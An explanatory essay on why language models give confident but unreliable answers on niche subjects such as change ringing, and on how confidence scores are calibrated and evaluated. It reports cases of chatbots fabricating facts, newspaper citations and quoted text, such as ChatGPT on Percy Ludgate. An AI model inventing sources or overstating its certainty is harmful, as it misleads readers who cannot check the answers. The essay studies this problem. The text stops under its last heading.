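# Language models on niche technical subjects: unreliable answers and the lack of calibrated confidence

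## Niche subjects, fluent answers and calibrated confidence

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions on obscure technical subjects as fluently as questions on common ones. They make more mistakes on the obscure subjects, and the person asking usually cannot spot them. Researchers want to know why models get rare facts wrong, and whether software could attach a dependable estimate of reliability to each answer.

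In early 2023, Ben Meyer asked ChatGPT for the benefits of change ringing, the English practice of ringing a set of bells in a constantly changing order. Simon Linford, then president of the Central Council of Church Bell Ringers (CCCBR), printed the whole reply in CCCBR's *President’s Blog #75* (2023). It listed exercise, memory, friendship, tradition and teamwork, all in the same confident tone. Linford thought it started well, but he doubted the claim that ringing is meditative and reduces stress, because he had recently worn a heart-rate monitor through a difficult peal (a long, unbroken performance) and the readings showed no sign of relaxation. One ringer's heart rate doesn't settle whether ringing relaxes people in general, and chatbots have changed a great deal since. But a learner couldn't tell from the reply's tone that the claim about stress was more doubtful than the claim that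 ringing takes concentration. A wrong answer to a technical question would have sounded just as confident, and the learner would have needed to be a ringer already to object to it.

Some hobbies give quicker feedback. A trumpet player posting as mediocreplayer (2025) on the forum Trumpetboards gave up on ChatGPT for teaching material, complaining that it could not get even a fingering chart right. Anyone with a trumpet can test a fingering in seconds. A niche subject has few texts about it in a model's training data and few people able to check an answer, and both shortages matter equally.

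### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a question, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary; the software picks one, usually among the likelier, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability that the model assigns to each token as it writes is the token probability. If the answer to a question $x$ runs to $T$ tokens, $y_1$ to $y_T$, the probability of the whole answer is the product of theirs:

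$$P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

Each token's probability depends on the question and on the tokens already on the page.

Developers first train the model on an enormous collection of text, adjusting its weights (the numbers inside it) to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. Nobody labels the sentences true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, so the model has only examples of fluent language to imitate.

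Suppose someone asks a model when a small society of hobbyists first met, and the model has written "The first meeting took place in". Practically every English text in the training data helps it learn that a year, a month or the name of a town should come next, so it will almost certainly produce one of these. But the correct year may appear only in perhaps two web pages and a newsletter. If those had little effect on the weights, the probability is spread over dozens of plausible years, and the model still outputs one of them. "1887" reads just as smoothly whether its probability was 4% or 99%. The model can learn to write fluently from English text in general, but its accuracy here depends on what the training data contained about this society. OpenAI makes the same contrast between spelling and a pet's birthday. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows consistent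 patterns, but a model can't work out the birthday from patterns in the rest of the data.

Niche subjects also have their own vocabulary, often ordinary words with special meanings. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, point to contracts, technical manuals and online communities that define such words in one place. The special meaning may appear on only a single glossary page, while the usual one is found throughout the language. A model that falls back on the usual meaning will misread the question and give an answer that still sounds sensible.

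Unreliable answers on niche subjects are more troublesome because readers take good prose as evidence of knowledge, and they have reason to. In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher P.D. Magnus (2025) observes that people who learn the language of a field tend to learn some of its substance too, so someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics. Chatbots break this correlation because training on existing text gives them the expert's style whether or not the content is right. Magnus also claims that a chatbot has no model of anything except discourse. This is much more contentious (he discusses a model trained on the board game Othello that did form an internal representation of the board), but his point about style requires only that a model can learn how experts write from far more text than it has on any one of their specialities.

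### The long tail

The long tail is the many facts that each appear rarely in training data. The term comes from the frequency curve, where the few common facts form a short, high head and the rest trail off for a long way. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), counts niche expertise as part of the long tail, along with rare entities, languages with little text online and thinly documented history.

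Their survey describes several ways in which training and use make a model less likely to produce rare facts. The expected adjustment to the weights from any one fact is proportional to how often the fact occurs, so a rare fact produces only a few scattered adjustments, which those from more common material then tend to overwrite. Training also rewards good guesses about the typical case. In the survey's example, a model may predict "peasant" for a person born in eighteenth-century France, which is a good guess about such people in general but doesn't help someone asking about a particular individual. Even if a fact survives in the weights, the model may not output it, because the software commonly discards the least likely tokens before it picks one, and the right token for a rare fact can be among them.

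Instead, the model often produces a hallucination, a plausible false statement presented as fact. It generates these statements by the same procedure as true ones, so what happens is less strange than the word suggests.

All this concerns parametric knowledge, which is what a model can answer from its weights without looking anything up. Many chatbots can also use retrieval, which means fetching documents, for instance by web search, and answering from them. Retrieval ought to help most with rare facts, since one good page can make up for the fact's rarity in the training data. But the page has to exist, the search has to find it, and the model has to interpret it as its author intended. In a subject with a handful of websites, any of these conditions can fail, and the answer may look no different from one based on a good page.

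A model can also abstain, by declining to answer or writing "I don't know". OpenAI treats abstention as a third kind of response, beside right answers and errors, and argues that it makes hallucinations avoidable in principle, even though some questions have no answer that a model could find. In OpenAI's example, a small model that has learned no Māori can simply respond to a question in Māori with "I don't know", whereas a model that has learned some has to estimate how far to rely on it. Niche subjects such as change ringing resemble the second case. The training data contain enough about them for a model to produce an answer, so a useful response depends on an estimate of how likely that answer is to be right.

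### Calibration

Magnus argues that it would make little sense to say that a certain chatbot is right, for example, 85% of the time, because accuracy varies with the chatbot, the topic and the wording of the question, and developers keep changing the product. A reliability score tries to avoid this problem by giving each answer a number that estimates the chance that the answer is right.

The confidence score can come from several sources. One is stated confidence, a probability or a phrase of certainty that the model writes when asked how sure it is. Another is semantic entropy, which measures how far repeated answers to one question differ in meaning. A third is token probabilities, which the model computes anyway but which need careful interpretation. An answer of ten tokens at 90% each has a probability of only about 35%, and a longer answer would score lower still without being any less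 likely to be true. Researchers often correct for length by taking the $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens, which brings this example back to 90%. Even then, the figure applies to one wording of a fact that could be worded in many other ways. Readers see the score, if at all, through a confidence indicator, which is whatever an interface shows about reliability, such as a number, a colour or a phrase.

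For a score to mean what it appears to mean, it has to be calibrated. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers given at 80%, 80% are right. For every level of confidence $c$,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

Researchers check this on a set of questions with known answers. They sort the model's answers into groups (bins) by confidence, and in each group compare the average confidence with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of those gaps, weighted by the size of the group:

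$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 60 are right, the gap for that group is 30 percentage points. If it also gives 300 answers with 70% confidence and 210 are right, that group has no gap. The first group has a quarter of the answers, so the ECE is a quarter of 30, or 7.5 percentage points.

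The formula uses absolute values, so an ECE of 7.5 points could come from too much confidence or too little. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, therefore also subtract accuracy from confidence. The difference was positive on average for the models they tested, which indicates overconfidence. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 answers given at 60% confidence, and on 60 of 100 given at 80%. If the two groups are in separate bins, each bin has a gap of 20 points, so the ECE is 20 points. If one bin holds all 200 answers, average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the ECE is zero.

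A similar cancellation can hide overconfidence on niche subjects. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence, 900 on common subjects and 100 on niche ones. If 840 of the common answers and 60 of the niche answers are right, 900 of the 1,000 are right and the group is perfectly calibrated. But a learner with a niche question gets an answer labelled 90% that has only a 60% chance of being right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) calls calibration a population-level property, so a good result on general questions does not guarantee a good result on any subject that makes up a small part of them. Magnus's complaint about overall accuracy figures applies here in a weaker form. A score for each answer is better than one figure for the whole chatbot, but somebody still has to test those scores on the kind of questions the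 reader will ask.

### The Brier score

ECE has another weakness, which is that a model can do well on it without distinguishing between questions at all. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that predicting the overall accuracy every time pushes it towards zero. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is harder to satisfy. For one answer given with confidence $c$ it is

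$$(c - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and the score for a whole test is the average. A right answer at 90% costs 0.01 and a wrong one costs 0.81.

The squaring may look arbitrary, but it makes honesty the best policy. Suppose the true chance that an answer is right is $q$, and the model reports $c$. The expected score is

$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

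The term $q(1-q)$ doesn't depend on what the model reports. The term $(c-q)^2$ is zero when $c = q$ and positive otherwise, so reporting the true probability gives the lowest expected score. With $q$ at 0.6, an honest 60% scores 0.24 on average and an inflated 90% scores 0.33. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. The plain distance between $c$ and $y$ lacks this property. With $q$ at 0.6, an honest 60% would score 0.48 on average and a reported 100% only 0.40, so a model trained on that measure would learn to exaggerate.

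### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A model that is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But if a reader has twenty of its answers and time to look up only five, the scores don't help them choose which five.

This score lacks discrimination, which is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, whether or not its numbers are calibrated. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right answer and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is how often the bet wins, counting a tie as half a win. Coin-flipping gives 0.5, and so does the model that always says 70%. A score that ranks every right answer above every wrong one gets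 1.

Another model could also be right on 70 answers out of 100, but give half of its answers at 90% confidence and half at 50%. If 45 of the 50 answers at 90% are right and 25 of the 50 at 50% are right, this model is also calibrated, with an ECE of zero. However, its AUROC is about 0.74, and a reader can check the 50% answers first. Its Brier score is also better, at 0.17 against 0.21 for the model that always gives 70%. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the Brier score splits into parts for calibration, resolution and uncertainty. Uncertainty is the 0.21 that comes from being right 70% of the time, resolution is the 0.04 reduction from sorting answers into more and less accurate groups, and the penalty for miscalibration is zero for both models.

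A confidence score can also rank right answers above wrong ones without being calibrated. If the second model wrote 99% where it now writes 90%, and 95% where it now writes 50%, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but the ECE would rise to 27 points. Researchers disagree about how much that matters. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful in deployment than calibrated scores. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC, on the grounds that the confidence figures models report are often on the wrong scale but may still put answers in the right order. Which view is right probably depends on the reader. A correct ranking can be enough for someone choosing which of twenty answers to look up. But someone deciding whether to act on a single answer needs a calibrated score, because 95% confidence in an answer that is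 equally likely to be right or wrong would badly mislead them.

For anyone building a reliability score, poor discrimination is a worse fault than poor calibration. With enough checked answers, a developer can find out that "99%" has meant 90% and "95%" has meant 50%, and relabel them. Relabelling can't fix a score that is the same for every answer. The checked answers have to come from the kind of question readers will use the score on, and it takes roughly a hundred of them to estimate the accuracy at one confidence level to within about ten percentage points. For general trivia, a developer can do this in an afternoon with an existing question set. In a niche subject, the developer has to find one of the few people who know the subject and ask them to mark a hundred answers for each confidence level.

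## Change ringing as a test of what a model knows

A short program can check many answers about change ringing, so a developer who needs marked answers doesn't always have to find a ringer. Otherwise it is a typical niche subject. According to Early Music America's *Change Ringers Find Math and Sport in Music*, about 7,000 towers worldwide have ringers, but only fifty of them are in the United States and Canada. Ringers have written about their art since the 1660s, but mostly for each other, and in a vocabulary taken from ordinary English, which gives a model many chances to fall back on the usual meanings. Bells hunt, dodge and lead, and a conductor calls a bob or a single. "Minor" means that six bells are changing places and has nothing to do with minor keys. Bell 1 is the highest in pitch, where most musicians would expect the lowest.

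### Rows, changes and places

A bell hung for change ringing swings through nearly a full circle, and one ringer controls it with a rope. The ringer can slow the bell or speed it up a little, but can't make it jump from striking first to striking fourth, and the main rule of ringing comes from this limit.

All the bells strike once each, and then they all strike again, usually in a different order. Ringers call each order a row and write it as a string of digits. On six bells they start with 123456, which they call rounds. The step from one row to the next is a change. In any change, a bell either keeps its place in the order or swaps with a neighbour.

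Place notation, the shorthand for changes, lists the places where bells stay put. Every other bell swaps with its neighbour. An x means that all three pairs swap, so 123456 becomes 214365. With 16, the bells in first and sixth place stay and the two pairs between them swap, so 214365 becomes 241635. The digits stand for places, not bells, so the bells that stay put in the second change are numbers 2 and 5.

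On six bells, only twelve of the 719 other rows can legally follow any given row. A model that wrote rows at random would almost immediately write an illegal one. A beginner could catch that mistake with a pencil, but mistakes that keep every change legal are much harder to see.

A method is a pattern of changes that ringers learn by heart, so that nobody has to call out each row. Its name ends with a word for the number of bells. *The Mathematics of Bell Ringing* (Hart, 2021) lists these words, including Doubles for five bells, Minor for six, Triples for seven and Major for eight. An extent contains every possible row exactly once. At two seconds a row, by Hart's figures, it takes 24 minutes on six bells and 22 hours 24 minutes on eight. On eight bells or more, ringers therefore nearly always ring only some of the rows. The performance has to be true, meaning that no row occurs twice, and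 a false one doesn't count even if the band rang it well.

### One digit in Plain Bob Minor

Plain Bob is one of the oldest and simplest methods. On six bells its first eleven changes are x16x16x16x16x16x, which lead from rounds to 132546:

| Change | Notation | Row |
|---|---|---|
| start | | 123456 |
| 1 | x | 214365 |
| 2 | 16 | 241635 |
| 3 | x | 426153 |
| 4 | 16 | 462513 |
| 5 | x | 645231 |
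| 6 | 16 | 654321 |
| 7 | x | 563412 |
| 8 | 16 | 536142 |
| 9 | x | 351624 |
| 10 | 16 | 315264 |
| 11 | x | 132546 |

Bell 1 moves out to sixth place, strikes there twice and comes back to the front. Ringers call this hunting, and so far every other bell is doing the same from a different starting point. The twelfth change decides what happens next:

| Twelfth change | Next row | If the bells repeat all twelve changes |
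|---|---|---|
| 12 | 135264 | Plain Bob, which returns to rounds after 60 changes |
| 14 | 123564 | rounds after 36 changes |
| 16 | 123456 | plain hunt, which is back in rounds already |

The twelve changes ending in 12 make one lead of Plain Bob. Successive leads end at 135264, 156342, 164523, 142635 and finally 123456, so five leads make a plain course of 60 changes with 60 different rows. To get more rows, the conductor calls "bob" near the end of a lead, and the ringers make the twelfth change 14 instead of 12 for that lead only.

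Suppose a chatbot writes out a plain course, puts 14 for 12 at the end of the first lead, and makes no other mistake. Every row after that is wrong. Bells 2, 3 and 5 are in each other's places, but 1, 4 and 6 are where they should be, so half the digits in each row are still right. After 60 changes the bells stand at 152436 instead of in rounds. An outsider comparing this course with the correct one would have no idea which to believe.

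### What a program can check

A program to test the chatbot's course might take twenty lines. It applies each change to the current row, checks whether the bells have already rung the new row, and at the end compares the last row with rounds. The course with one wrong digit would fail only the final check, because all its changes are legal and no row occurs twice, but the bells don't come back to rounds.

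A more consistent mistake would pass every check. If the chatbot gave Plain Bob as ending every lead with 14, the bells would return to rounds after 36 legal changes, with 36 different rows. This isn't Plain Bob, but a program can detect the error only if it has a list of methods with their names. A program can work out everything that follows from the notation, but the link between a notation and a name is a convention, which a model has to remember or look up, like the year a society was founded.

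The rules are also enough to answer some questions that seem to need an experienced ringer. A learner might ask whether bobs are enough to get all 720 rows of Plain Bob Minor. They aren't, and we can show this by counting swaps. Each x swaps three pairs of bells, and each 12, 14 or 16 swaps two. Bell 1 comes first only in the last two rows of a lead. Because every lead has six x's, both of these rows are always an even number of swaps away from rounds, with or without a bob. But half of the 120 rows that begin with 1 are an odd number of swaps away, so plain leads and bobs can't reach them. The conductor needs the other call, the single, which makes the twelfth change 1234 and swaps only the last pair.

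Checking whether a composition is "true" takes more than looking for repeated rows. A quarter peal of Minor can be made by adding 540 changes to an extent, a practice Simon Linford calls odd in the CCCBR blog post that carried the ChatGPT text. The extent already uses all 720 possible rows, so the extra 540 must be repeats. Ringers accept this, but a program that rejected any repeated row would mark every such quarter peal as false.

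Rules like these still give developers a rare opportunity to build a reliability score, because a program could set thousands of questions about rows and leads and mark the answers. That would be more than enough to recalibrate a model's confidence on such questions. It wouldn't tell a ringer how far to trust an answer given with 80% confidence about the history of a ringing society, because there the model relies on memory and no program can mark its answers.

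### What ringers have reported

Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of 2025 or 2026 models on change ringing, so the evidence is scarce and anecdotal. *Ringing World Index 2025*, the year's index to the ringers' weekly paper, The Ringing World, has entries for algorithms and computer use but none for AI or ChatGPT. Ringers may have discussed chatbots under another heading or on social media, but chatbots don't seem to be a major preoccupation.

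The existing reports are mostly from 2023. The ChatGPT text on the benefits of ringing, which makes the claim about calm that Linford disputed, is so generic that most of its paragraphs could be about rowing with a few changes. Its one attempt to explain ringing describes "each bell being rung in a different order for each sequence". This is muddled, because an order applies to all the bells together, and a single bell only has a place in it. The text couldn't teach anyone to ring, but the muddle does little harm because nobody is likely to use it for that.

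In June of that year another ringer, who keeps a blog, found a description of a bell ringer's job on a website that used AI to write job descriptions. It said the ringer would ring the bells when visitors arrived, issue them with passes, and be able to lift heavy bells. The blogger laughed at it but called it convincing, and thought that people who knew nothing about ringing might believe it. The model seems to have confused the everyday meaning of ringing a bell with the specialist one, since the text reads like a description of a receptionist's job with a church tower added. Church bells hang in a frame and the larger ones weigh tonnes, so ringers don't lift them.

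Both examples are about the history of change ringing, and neither text covers rows or methods, where ringing becomes technical. The examples also don't establish an error rate for any model.

Ringers also make mistakes. In the same post, Linford says his local band would have completed an extent a week earlier but for "an irrecoverable difference of opinion as to what happens at a single". If some of the band swap one pair and the others swap two, bells end up in the same place in the order within a row or so. Everybody hears the mistake and the conductor has to stop the ringing, whereas someone reading a wrong answer on a screen gets no such signal.

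### An article about a society that may not exist

A more recent example comes from LLMpedia, an online encyclopedia that language models wrote from parametric knowledge alone. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote its page *Society for Church Bell Ringers*. According to the page, the society is a voluntary association with a president, thousands of members and headquarters in the City of London, and it dates from the "19th century". Web searches find no society of this name, although a small or long-dissolved one could have existed. The nearest real body is the Central Council of Church Bell Ringers, which ringers founded in 1891 and which also has a president. The council's page *What do we do?* gives its purpose as representing ringers and securing the future of the art. GPT-5-mini may have garbled the Central Council, combined several societies, or invented one with a plausible name.

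Parts of the page are right. The Whitechapel and Taylor's bell foundries are real, and ringers do name methods after places such as Cambridge and Lincolnshire. But across seven sections, the page names no founder or president, gives no year for any event and includes nothing about how a method works. Instead it refers to famous institutions, many of them connected to the society only by resemblance. For instance, the society's training programmes "mirror" those of trade guilds, and its governance "echoes" models at the National Trust, a claim that seems hard to disprove.

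*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) explains how such pages come about. The researchers first had GPT-5-mini write an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, with links to other subjects. Their software merged duplicate links, used a model to remove generic ones such as "engineer", and queued the rest for articles of their own. They stopped after about a million articles. The bell ringers' society is four links away from Bush, and the last of those links was in the article on Great St Mary's Church. GPT-5-mini supplied the society's name in that article, and the software then had it write an article under that name without first checking whether the society existed. *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a later paper about the website, warns that a page's presence is no evidence that its subject exists.

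They also measured how much of the encyclopedia they could confirm. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, picked out up to ten factual claims from each article in a sample and compared them with the Wikipedia article on the same subject. It labelled each claim supported, refuted or, if the evidence didn't settle it, insufficient. For subjects without a Wikipedia article, it used pages from 133 selected websites.

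| Subjects in the sample | Subjects with usable evidence | Supported | Refuted | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one link from the start | 10 of 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| four links from the start | 134 of 200 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| six links from the start | 102 of 200 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| random | 567 of 1,000 | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| not in Wikipedia | 311 of 433 | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

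In the March paper, Saeed and Razniewski take the low and steady share of refuted claims to mean that GPT-5-mini doesn't produce more falsehoods on less well-known subjects. They think the outside evidence runs out before the model's knowledge does. An example in the later paper gives this some support. For an article on a learned society's annual meeting, they could confirm only four of ten claims with Wikipedia, but the selected websites supported five of the other six.

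But their reading is much too generous for a page like the one on the bell ringers' society. To refute a claim, the checking model needs a source that covers the point and contradicts it, and nobody writes pages to deny that an unknown society exists. The worst inventions should therefore be marked "insufficient" or be missing from the percentages, which leave out the 122 of 433 subjects outside Wikipedia that had no usable evidence. Vague comparisons with the National Trust are likely to be missing too, because the checking model was instructed to pick out definite statements. The abstract of the later paper is more careful, and allows that an insufficient claim could be either rare knowledge or a plausible hallucination. The refuted share is also unreliable. When a human annotator reviewed 99 verdicts, a third of them "refuted", the number of refuted claims fell from 33 to 24.

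So neither 1.2% nor 30.5% is the chance that a claim on the society's page is wrong. If the society doesn't exist, nearly all the page's claims about it are false, and the audit could not have detected this. Comparing models wouldn't show whether it exists either. Saeed and Razniewski had two other models build encyclopedias from the same starting point, and only 7.3% of subjects appeared in all three. A society's absence from the other two would therefore be very weak evidence that GPT-5-mini had made it up.

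### Working an answer out

Letting a model reason longer before it answers may not help with questions of this kind. When Saeed and Razniewski gave GPT-5-mini a slightly larger reasoning budget, its precision fell in every configuration they tested, including from 94.7% to 90.7% in the one they used for the full run. Precision here is the share of claims that were supported, out of those the evidence could settle. The researchers attribute the drop to speculative detail in the longer reasoning, which is plausible, but they don't report testing this explanation.

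We shouldn't expect the same for rows and changes, because a model with the notation in front of it can apply one change at a time without knowing anything else about ringing. Nobody seems to have published a trial of this with bells, but hobbyists have tried something close to it with Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical game on a grid of cells, each live or dead. At every step, or generation, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are live, and a live cell survives if two or three are. As in ringing, the rules are simple, one mistake spoils everything after it, and free software can check the result.

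The forum thread *ChatGPT 3.5 and Google Bard on Life* (MDA, TheWayOfTheCon and hotcrystal0, 2026) includes good and bad results from August 2026 or soon after. MDA asked ChatGPT for a picture of the smallest known spaceships (patterns that travel across the grid) at each speed. The picture's caption listed several speeds as having no known spaceships. One was one cell per generation, which MDA pointed out is impossible in Life. Another was one cell every two generations, the speed of some of the best-known spaceships in the game.

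Another member, UnbihexiumFan, described a long session with Anthropic's Claude but didn't say which version. UnbihexiumFan asked for a new variant of Life in which the arrangement of the neighbours matters as well as their number, and then for a discovery in it. Claude couldn't run code in that conversation. It declined at first, saying it would be making up any discovery, and agreed to work by hand only after some encouragement. It traced several small patterns, and UnbihexiumFan checked them in a simulator and found them all accurate. Claude then produced a spaceship that moves one cell every five generations. The ship was already known from a closely related variant, but it doesn't exist in ordinary Life, and UnbihexiumFan was "fairly impressed".

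Claude got the next pattern wrong, tracing it to a stable block of four cells at generation 10. UnbihexiumFan said there was a mistake but not where, and Claude then found a birth it had missed between generations 8 and 9. The new trace correctly ended in a ring of eight cells at generation 13.

This is one session with one hobbyist, who chose what to post. Still, the result is much better than a caption with an impossible spaceship in it, and it would be wrong to assume that a current model can't follow Plain Bob through sixty changes. But Claude said it had rechecked its work, down to the individual dead cells, both for the spaceship, which was right, and for the pattern that went wrong, so a reader without a simulator couldn't have used that assurance to tell whether an answer was right. Much of the early trouble was also with conventions. Hobbyists use letters for the different arrangements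 of neighbours, and Claude garbled the rule when it wrote it out in full. Before it could start tracing, it had to rebuild the table of letters with help from a post on the same forum. The letters are arbitrary, like the name "Plain Bob", so a model can't work them out by careful reasoning.

A chatbot that can run code doesn't need to trace the rows by hand. It can write a program to work them out, and the rows will be right as long as the program and the notation are. Not every user can get a chatbot to do this. UnbihexiumFan had heard that Claude could run scripts but couldn't get it to, and suspected that the free version was to blame. Running code also doesn't correct errors of memory. If a model misremembers the 12 in the notation as 14, its program will produce 36 legal rows, which the model may well present as a plain course of Plain Bob Minor. A reliability score for such an answer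 would need one figure for the calculation, close to 100%, and another for the model's memory of the method. A chatbot could raise the second figure by looking the method up.

### False peals in print

Ringers struggled to tell whether compositions were true long before language models existed. A peal on eight or more bells has at least 5,000 changes, and proving one of 5,003 by comparing every row with every other would take about 12.5 million comparisons. Composers used shortcuts, which left room for error. Graham John has entered every composition published in *The Ringing World* from 1911 to 1919 in Complib, an online library of compositions. *False Peal Compositions and Performances from 1911-1919* (John, 2025) lists nine peals from those years whose compositions appear to be false.

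Other ringers had caught several of these within months. But a peal at Ashton-under-Lyne in 1915 wasn't reported as false until 1944, and one on handbells in Birmingham in 1917 wasn't reported until 1974. John could find no earlier report for a peal of 5,003 changes at Chesterfield in February 1918, so the mistake may have gone unnoticed for 107 years. Neither Felstead nor Pealbase, two databases of historical peals, had marked this peal or a 1912 peal at Erdington as false. John also found many more false compositions in print that he couldn't connect with any performance. He doesn't say how many, so there is no error rate for human composers to compare with a model's.

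Compositions like these may also be in models' training text. A model that reproduced the Chesterfield composition from memory, digit for digit, would still give the wrong answer to a conductor who wanted a true peal, because the composition repeats a row. A checking program would find the repeated row in well under a second.

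## How errors rise as facts get rarer

People who know nearly everything on record about someone can come close to checking a biography of that person, though no program can check one. Percy Ludgate, an Irishman who died in 1922 at 39, designed a mechanical computer that nobody built. He described it in a 1909 paper, mentioned it again in 1914, and left few other traces. In *ChatGPT's Astonishing Fabrications about Percy Ludgate*, Coghlan, Randell and O'Boyle checked O'Boyle's April 2023 conversation with ChatGPT against their own research.

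ChatGPT gave the correct years for Ludgate's birth and death. It wrongly wrote that he studied engineering at University College Cork and worked as a civil engineer; he worked as an accountant and didn't go to university. It also wrongly wrote that he designed an "Analytical Engine No. 2" after reading about Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of the Analytical Engine. Ludgate called his design the Analytical Machine, and wrote in 1909 that he had finished a first version before he knew of Babbage's work.

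O'Boyle asked for evidence of the engineering career, and ChatGPT cited an article in The Irish Times of 14 October 1922. When he asked for the text, it supplied a headline, a page number and a paragraph of convincing period prose. It cited six newspaper items in the conversation. Coghlan and colleagues looked up the five attributed to The Irish Times and found nothing about Ludgate in any of them, but they hadn't yet checked the sixth, in the Cork Examiner. One of the five supposedly carried a photograph of Ludgate with his unbuilt machine. Another supposedly reported his death at 46, although ChatGPT had earlier given his age correctly. ChatGPT also said there was no evidence that Ludgate had been an accountant. When O'Boyle told it that he had been, it apologised and quoted "practical experience in accountancy" from another of the five items, a letter. It had already supplied the letter's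 full text, which didn't contain those words.

The small size of the record on Ludgate made these fabrications easy to spot. Even a specialist who saw an unfamiliar claim about Babbage might assume it came from one of the many books about him. An unknown newspaper article about Ludgate stood out at once, and the researchers could use its date and page number to check whether it existed. They couldn't trace a claimed job at a real London engineering firm, but they listed it for investigation because a true claim can be missing from a small record.

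To show that errors become more common as facts get rarer, researchers need thousands of questions, not just one conversation with a 2023 chatbot, and a measure of how rare each answer is.

### Counting the documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents were relevant to each question. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They used software that recognises names to search 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks. Most of the models they used had public training data, including BLOOM, whose largest version has 176 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts).

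The counts of relevant documents are rough. The researchers read one counted document for each of 300 questions. A third of these documents contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. A question with ten documents counted as relevant may therefore have only about three that answer it.

Even so, the counts predicted accuracy well. The largest BLOOM model answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. People who were given the background text did best on the questions about the rarest facts, which suggests that those questions are not harder in themselves.

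Kandpal and colleagues also tested directly whether the number of relevant documents affects accuracy. They trained a smaller model, chose 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained the model again. This removed about 30% of the training text. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had lost many documents. The deletion made little difference on questions that had only a few to lose, because the first model had already done badly on them. The experiment is good evidence that a model needs many documents to learn a fact, and it suggests that a handful often has almost no effect.

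Training on more text of the same kind probably wouldn't help much, because a fact that is rare in one large text collection is usually rare in others. When the researchers compared five collections, the document counts for the same questions had rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Larger models did better on rare facts, but accuracy rose slowly with size. The trend line for questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents reached human accuracy at about 10^18 parameters, more than five million times the size of the largest BLOOM model. The figure in the paper's introduction is 10^15. Neither number is very useful as a forecast, since both depend on developers changing nothing except size.

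### Popularity as a warning sign

Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't count how many documents cover a subject. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) instead used monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, which are easier to get. They generated a set of about 14,000 questions, called PopQA, from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The questions cover 16 kinds of fact, such as a person's occupation or a film's director.

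GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, answered 35% of the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. A much smaller model, with 20 billion parameters, answered 16% of those 4,000 correctly. Some of these correct answers must have been guesses, because a model can often infer a nationality from a surname. Mallen and colleagues concluded that size mainly helps with popular facts, whereas Kandpal and colleagues called it highly beneficial for rare ones. The two groups defined rarity differently. In practice they disagree less than these conclusions suggest, because both expected that developers would need a remedy other than larger models.

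A more recent test found an even steeper drop. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted subjects into three groups by page views and questioned LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model from Meta. The model answered correctly for 5% of the least popular subjects and 52% of the most popular. The strongest models of 2026 are far more capable, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to them.

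An interface could use a subject's Wikipedia page views to show a crude reliability score before the model answers. If it showed 5% for obscure subjects and 52% for famous ones, the score would be calibrated for this model on questions like these. But it would be of little use to a bell ringer, because nearly every subject in ringing has few page views and would get the same low score.

Errors may be easier to detect on obscure subjects. In the most popular group of subjects, 14% of LLaMA's answers were errors for which its internal representation of the subject was about as strong as for a right answer. In the least popular group, only 1% of answers were errors of this kind, and another 94% were errors with a weaker internal representation. A developer with access to the model's internals might be able to use that weakness to flag likely errors.

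*Popular but Wrong* (2025) compared several measures of rarity and found that the best predictor of accuracy was how often the subject and the right answer appear together. A developer who doesn't know the right answer could instead count how often the subject appears with the model's answer, but this is risky because wrong answers tended to be more popular than the right ones or more strongly associated with the subject. ChatGPT called Ludgate's machine the "Analytical Engine", which fits this tendency because that is the name of a machine by the far more famous Babbage.

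### When a common fact displaces a rare one

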